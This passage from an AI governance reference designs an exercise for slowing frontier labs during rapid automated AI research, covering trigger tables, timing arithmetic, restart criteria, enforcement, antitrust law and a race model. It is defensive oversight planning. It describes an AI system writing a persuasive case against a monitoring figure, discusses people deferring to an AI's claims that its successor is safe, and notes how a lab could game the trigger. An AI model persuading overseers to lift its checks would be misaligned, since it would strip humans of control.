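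Regulators in the other fields also had power before they needed to use it. A reactor can't run without a licence from the NRC, and by 2009 the Federal Reserve already supervised banks and Congress had approved money to rescue them. The United States has no federal body with such power over AI labs, and the European Commission's power covers only models in Europe. The Bangladesh scheme suggests that a binding arrangement can begin as a contract, without a new law, if someone provides the money and lets an outsider read the indicator.

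The most serious difference is that people in the other fields know what to do once the threshold is crossed. More capital absorbs losses, cash buys food, and a higher wall holds back more water. If AI systems took over all of a lab's research, stopping would give people time, but nobody yet knows which safeguards would make it safe to start again. A binding arrangement for AI would therefore need a rule for restarting as well as one for stopping. The other fields offer little help with the restarting rule, since even the nuclear rules depend on engineers knowing how to fix the plant.

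## How could labs and governments run an exercise that binds them?

A frontier lab could run a binding exercise now, because it controls its own computing power, its staff's access to models and its releases. It would have to decide beforehand what it will do if the exercise goes badly, and give an outsider the means to enforce that decision. The US government could take part, but it would need a new law before it could order every lab to slow down.

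The idea comes from Anthropic (2026), which asked in a May 2026 research agenda for its institute how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and what kind of tabletop exercise would really test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments. It also asked how to measure the speed of AI research and whether companies or governments should have the power to slow it. A month later, Anthropic said any credible pause would need a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge both.

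### What labs and think tanks have proposed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the most signatures of any of the proposals but commits its signatories to the least. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the number soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

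The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, tried to define "pacing" more precisely. Under its definition, experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A lab that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research into safety work, defences against AI-driven attacks, or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, to write guidelines with such thresholds and "if-then" commitments. It doesn't ask the government or the labs to commit to following them, because it thinks the main benefit would come from planning together. But British officials had plenty of plans after Cygnus, and most of its lessons had still not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived.

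In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each lab would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

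In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable but called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adopted a small version of this limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also waiting at least six more weeks before it starts training its next model.

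Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Still, of these proposals, Anthropic's rule comes closest to a trigger, since it names an event, an action and a period. It lacks an outside judge with the power to enforce it. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so the company could presumably end it at any time.

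OpenAI's proposals are less specific. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, starting with voluntary ones and followed by federal law. He wrote that labs should slow down if they can't otherwise meet a safety standard, but he didn't say what the standard should be.

Other proposals focus on finished models. In June, Amodei published an essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would be mandatory. According to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, the government could "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment showed unacceptable risks.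 If this power applied only to public release, a lab could still use the model to build its successor.

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in September. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the terms as instructions for companies to press ahead and police themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

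### Who takes part, and with what data

Nobody has published a complete design for the fire drill Anthropic asked about. The design here is this reference's own and combines these proposals with practices from banking, disaster aid and nuclear power. No lab has tried it, and the numbers are only illustrations.

The people who would make the real decision have to take part. At the fictional lab, these are the chief executive, the research director, the head of computing, the security chief and at least two board members. The government should send officials who could sign an order themselves, rather than their advisers. For one round, a deputy should take over from the chief executive without warning, because an acceleration could begin while the chief executive is on a plane. The exercise should fit into a day, because these people are unlikely to give much more time than that.

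Participants work from the lab's own records for the past three months, which the facilitator alters only where the scenario requires it. With invented data, they would skip what may be the hardest part, finding out whether anyone can produce the real figures. IFP suggests several figures that labs could track, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, and how often a person reviews each kind of task. If the lab needs nine days to produce one of these, participants have already found a serious problem.

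Using real data means letting outsiders see a lab's secrets. The lab can limit the risk by showing everything to the evaluators who already work in its offices and showing officials only the figures a decision depends on. IFP thinks worries about disclosure are manageable because the leading labs probably already know most of the industry's general technical facts. This argument is less convincing for a new training method, which a lab could reasonably keep from everyone except the evaluators.

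### Playing through a week in a morning

The facilitator gives the participants pieces of news, known as injects, at set times. If half an hour of play stands for a day, the morning could go like this:

- 9:00, day 1: AI systems designed the experiments that used 53% of last week's research computing power. The lab's threshold is 50%.
- 9:30, day 2: The research director asks to let an unchecked model plan the next training run, which would save three weeks.
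- 10:00, day 3: A rival announces a model that its predecessor largely built.
- 10:30, day 4: The lab's best AI system writes a persuasive ten-page argument that the 53% figure is wrong.
- 11:00, day 5: A government official asks whether the lab will slow down, and wants an answer within the hour.

After each inject, and before anyone speaks, participants write down what they would do, how likely they think it is that the lab has crossed its threshold, and who has the authority to decide. If they talked first, most would probably drift towards the chief executive's opinion. The written answers also show whether they agree on who decides. If four people name four different decision-makers, the lab needs to settle who decides before it addresses the threshold.

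The inject on day 4 tests how much people rely on AI advice. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) doubts that people would resist a superhuman AI's argument that its even more capable successor is safe. He notes that experienced judges may already defer to simple software that labels a defendant "high-risk". Banning AI advice would be unrealistic, because staff will need AI to analyse the data. Observers can compare what participants wrote before and after reading the AI's argument. The facilitator should make the argument right in some runs and wrong in others, so that participants can't succeed by always trusting it or always ignoring it. The trigger should rest on arithmetic simple enough for a person to check in a spreadsheet.

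Some of the alarms should also be false. If stopping were always the right answer, participants would learn to stop without looking at the evidence, just as nuclear plant staff learned to expect each class of emergency in turn.

The day ends with a real action, as in a fire drill, where people actually leave the building. The head of computing stops a real training job and starts moving its chips to safety checks while the evaluators time it. A small job is enough to test whether the staff know how to do this, but the lab would occasionally have to use a large one to learn how long a full-scale move takes.

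### A table of triggers

The lab brings a draft table of triggers to the exercise, and the exercise shows which rows would work. For the fictional lab, the table could look like this:

| Measure | Threshold | Action | Owner | Deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research computing power used by experiments that AI systems designed | Weekly average above 50% | Cut the share to 25% and move 38% of all computing power to checks | Head of computing | 3 days after evaluators confirm the figure | Embedded evaluators |
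| Use of a model in research before its checks are complete | Any use | Cut off the model's access | Security chief | 1 hour | Embedded evaluators |
| Staff's ability to explain ten randomly chosen projects without AI | Two or more failures | Stop the projects that staff can't explain | Research director | 1 day | Outside auditors |
| Outside estimate of the speed-up factor | Range of estimates includes 3 | Inform the government and call a board meeting | Chief executive | 1 day | Evaluators from another organisation |

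The last row only makes people talk to each other, because estimates of the speed-up factor arrive late and cover a wide range.

A lab could game the first row by having a person approve each experiment an AI proposes and counting it as the person's own. The evaluators should therefore sample the approvals and check how quickly they were made, since someone who approved 400 experiments in an hour didn't design them.

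### One trigger, worked through

To set up the first row, the board begins by deciding how much progress it will allow between the first sign of an acceleration and the slowdown. Suppose it chooses three months' worth at the old pace, or 91 days. If research is running six times as fast as before, the lab will use this up in about 15 days, so the whole response has to be shorter than that:

| Step | Days | Old-pace progress at six times the speed |
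|---|---|---|
| Measure the weekly average | 7 | 42 days |
| Evaluators check the figure | 3 | 18 days |
| Head of computing decides | 1 | 6 days |
| Staff move the computing power | 2 | 12 days |
| Total | 13 | 78 days |

The 13-day response just fits. If the head of computing had to wait three weeks for a board meeting instead of deciding in a day, the response would take 33 days, and the lab would make 198 days' worth of progress before it slowed down. The board therefore has to give the head of computing, in advance, the authority to make this decision. Above a sevenfold speed-up, even 13 days is too long, and the lab would have to measure over a shorter period.

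In the first round of the exercise, the weekly figure is 53%. The evaluators find that five percentage points come from routine tests that the lab shouldn't have counted, so the true figure is 48% and the alarm was false. In a later round, the figure is 58%. The same correction lowers it only to 53%, so the head of computing has to act. The table also needs a rule for cases in which the evaluators can't settle the figure within three days. If the slowdown goes ahead by default, nobody gains by prolonging the dispute.

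Without the evaluators' check, every false alarm would lead to a slowdown. Moving 38% of the lab's computing power for two weeks uses about 1.5% of the year's supply, so three false alarms would use less than 5%. The lab could spare that much, but the check ends most false alarms within three days and takes very few resources.

Suppose the drill shows that moving the computing power takes 12 days instead of two, because the lab has promised part of it to customers. The response would then take 23 days, during which the lab would make 138 days' worth of progress, far more than the board allowed. A binding exercise needs a stronger consequence than the recommendation to look into the customer contracts that an ordinary exercise would produce.

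### When may the lab speed up again?

The table also needs a rule for ending a slowdown. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic for describing a pause button without criteria for ending the pause.

Exit criteria are hard to agree on. In October 2026, Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

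Conitzer's explanation is that people had different outcomes in mind. Self-improvement could produce a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly within computers, AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking people can't understand. Better cybersecurity would help a lot with the first outcome and hardly at all with the last.

The fictional lab can start by deciding when it may return to the pace it had before the trigger fired. The evaluators could allow this once every model in use has passed its checks and staff can explain a fresh sample of projects without AI help. Meeting these conditions would show that people have caught up with what the lab has already built, but not that full recursive self-improvement is safe. Nobody has yet written conditions for that, so the board could rule it out until somebody does. This is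 close to OpenAI's stated view, since Lehane wrote that labs shouldn't pursue the fully autonomous version until they can do it safely.

### Making the result stick

The board should decide the consequences of failing the exercise before it takes place. At the fictional lab, it could resolve that if the staff miss a deadline in the exercise, the lab has 30 days to fix the problem and show in a second drill that the fix works. If it doesn't, the threshold automatically falls from 50% to 35%, so that a slow response at least starts earlier. In those 30 days, the lab would make two months' worth of progress at a speed-up of two and six months' worth at a speed-up of six, which is a good reason to hold the first exercise soon.

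A later board could repeal the resolution, so somebody outside the lab has to be able to enforce it. A large lab in California could put the table into the safety framework that state law requires it to publish and follow, but the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would hardly deter it. The lab could also deposit a much larger sum with a trustee, who would give the money to independent safety research if the evaluators certified that the lab had missed a deadline. This would work like the flood aid in Bangladesh, where the parties set the money aside first and an outside measurement triggered its release.

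Lawsuits could also provide some enforcement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. A lab that ignored its own published trigger would find it harder to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care. Its lawyers might therefore advise against publishing a table, which is one reason to legally require every lab to publish one.

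Pressure to waive a trigger will be greatest in the week it fires. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin points out that the stock market gives labs a strong incentive not to slow down, and AI shares fell after lab leaders called for restraint in September. But investors don't always punish short delays. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its 14-day wait.

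Waivers should be possible, because a threshold can turn out to be wrong, but the lab can make them slow and embarrassing. Only the board could grant one, for no more than 14 days, and it would have to publish its reasons along with the evaluators' opinion. Changes that make a trigger stricter would take effect at once, but changes that loosen it would take effect only after 90 days, so nobody could escape a trigger that had just fired by loosening it.

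Within a month of the exercise, the lab would publish the table, the time each action took, and every correction it still has to make, with the person responsible and a deadline. It could withhold details that would help rivals or hackers, as long as the evaluators may say whether those details affect the conclusions. The evaluators would also need a contract that the lab can't cancel at short notice, so that it can't get rid of them when they become inconvenient.

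The lab should schedule the next exercise by progress rather than by the calendar. If it repeats the exercise after every six months' worth of progress at the old pace, it will hold one every three months when progress is twice as fast and every month when progress is six times as fast. Monthly exercises would be justified at that speed, even if they seem excessive for a chief executive, because a plan made three months earlier would predate 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

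A lab could do all of this without anyone's permission. Doing so would also answer David Sacks, a former Trump official, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their appeals were just a bid to capture their regulators (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

### If rivals carry on

A lab that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival. According to Martin, the labs seem to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

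Conitzer examines whether it really is one. In a simple model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Whoever starts gets a benefit of 1, and each process that starts does expected damage *r* to both players. In one version the risks add up, so two processes do twice the damage. In the other they don't add up at all, perhaps because such processes either always end in catastrophe or never do. Your own payoffs in four cases are:

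| Do the risks add up? | Damage *r* | Both start | Only you start | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Yes | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| No | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

With damage of 0.25, both players should start, and both gain. With damage of 0.75, each is better off starting whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and on Conitzer's payoffs it occurs whenever the risks add up and *r* is between 0.5 and 1. When the risks add up and the damage is 1.5, starting hurts a player even if the rival has already started, so each should hold back even if the other doesn't.

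In the last row, your best choice is to copy the rival. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one always lights candles, the other may as well light them too. Both would prefer no candles, and neither has a reason to cheat once they trust each other.

The row a lab is in therefore determines what it needs from its rivals. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab would break a promise whenever it could do so secretly, so an agreement needs inspection and penalties. In the flammable house, it could be enough for each lab to publish its triggers and let outsiders confirm that it acts on them. During the exercise, participants could write down how large they think *r* is and whether the risks add up. If a lab's leaders turned out to believe they are in the third row, they would have no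 reason to wait for anyone.

The model is highly simplified. It has only two players, who face the same damage and make a single all-or-nothing choice. Real labs automate their research gradually. Conitzer notes that a clearly defined red line could turn gradual automation into a yes-or-no decision, and a trigger does much the same. Conitzer also warns that nobody understands the risks well enough to know the value of *r*.

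A short slowdown sets a lab back much less than giving up self-improvement. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind. A two-week slowdown would use up roughly two weeks of that lead, so American labs could slow down for several false alarms and stay ahead, but not if they paused for a year.

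A formal agreement between labs to slow down together would raise antitrust problems. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking whether the competitors had good reasons. In a case about engineers who refused to bid against each other on price, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition endangers public safety. A lab that decides alone to pause, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk. The risk is greater if several labs each sign a contract with the same auditor, who can make all of them pause when one lab's model fails a test, and greatest if the labs sign an agreement with one another. Felstead points out that commitment, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective but also help to prove that an agreement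 exists.

The fictional lab should therefore adopt its table alone, without negotiating thresholds with its rivals. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. But a lab that wants to promise "we will slow down if you do" should talk to its lawyers first, because a court might read this as an offer. A law requiring every lab to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

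Labs could practise checking on each other before any real agreement exists. IFP proposes a contest in which teams from labs and governments receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The results would be more objective than those of most exercises, because a team either detects a violation or doesn't. Practice is needed because, by IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for verifying such agreements.

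### A government with days to decide

The US government can already act against a lab within hours. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. But the government lacks a power to slow AI research on grounds that everyone knows beforehand.

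Suppose Congress created such a power and the fictional lab crossed its threshold. If officials waited until the lab had finished its 13-day response, then took three days to collect figures from other labs, one to decide and two to carry out an order, the process would last 19 days. At six times the old pace, the lab would make 114 days' worth of progress in that time, exceeding the limit of 91. The evaluators should therefore alert the government on day 7, when they start to check the lab's figure. Officials could collect the other labs' figures during that three-day check, decide on day 11 and have the order in force by day 13.

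They would also need a decision rule. For example, if AI designs more than 50% of the experiments at two or more of the four largest labs, all four must cut that share to 25% for 14 days. A lab that refuses to report counts as being above the threshold. In the exercise, officials might learn on day 10 that one rival is at 56%, another is at 41% and the third won't answer. They would then order the cut, because the lab that didn't answer counts as the second above 50%. Without the rule, they would probably spend the next week arguing about how to interpret the missing report.

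For now, American officials could practise everything except the order itself, because compelling a lab to hand over its figures or slow down would take legislation. CAISI could collect figures from labs that volunteer them and publish a draft of the rule. IFP wants CAISI to place its own staff inside the labs, which would give the government information that doesn't depend on what a lab's managers choose to report.

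An American order also wouldn't bind labs in China. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with rival governments would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, while a speed limit on self-improvement would be among the hardest. The White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An exercise could include a test call to find out who answers and whether that person could tell a rogue AI from an American cyberattack.

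A government could also abuse an emergency power over AI research to punish a lab it dislikes or protect one it favours. Axios notes that critics already accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and IFP's criteria for new policies include not creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. The law should therefore limit the power to the measures in the published table and apply the same threshold to every large lab. Any order should lapse after 14 days unless a court extends it on the basis of new figures. A lab's own slowdown should instead last until the evaluators lift it, because a lab is more likely to restart too early than too late.

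These limits would make it harder to respond to a danger not listed in the table. The government could still use its other powers, as it did in June, but it would have to defend their use separately. The exercise should also test the limits. In one round, the facilitator could play a presidential aide who wants the order to cover only a lab that has criticised the administration, and observers would record whether any officials refused.
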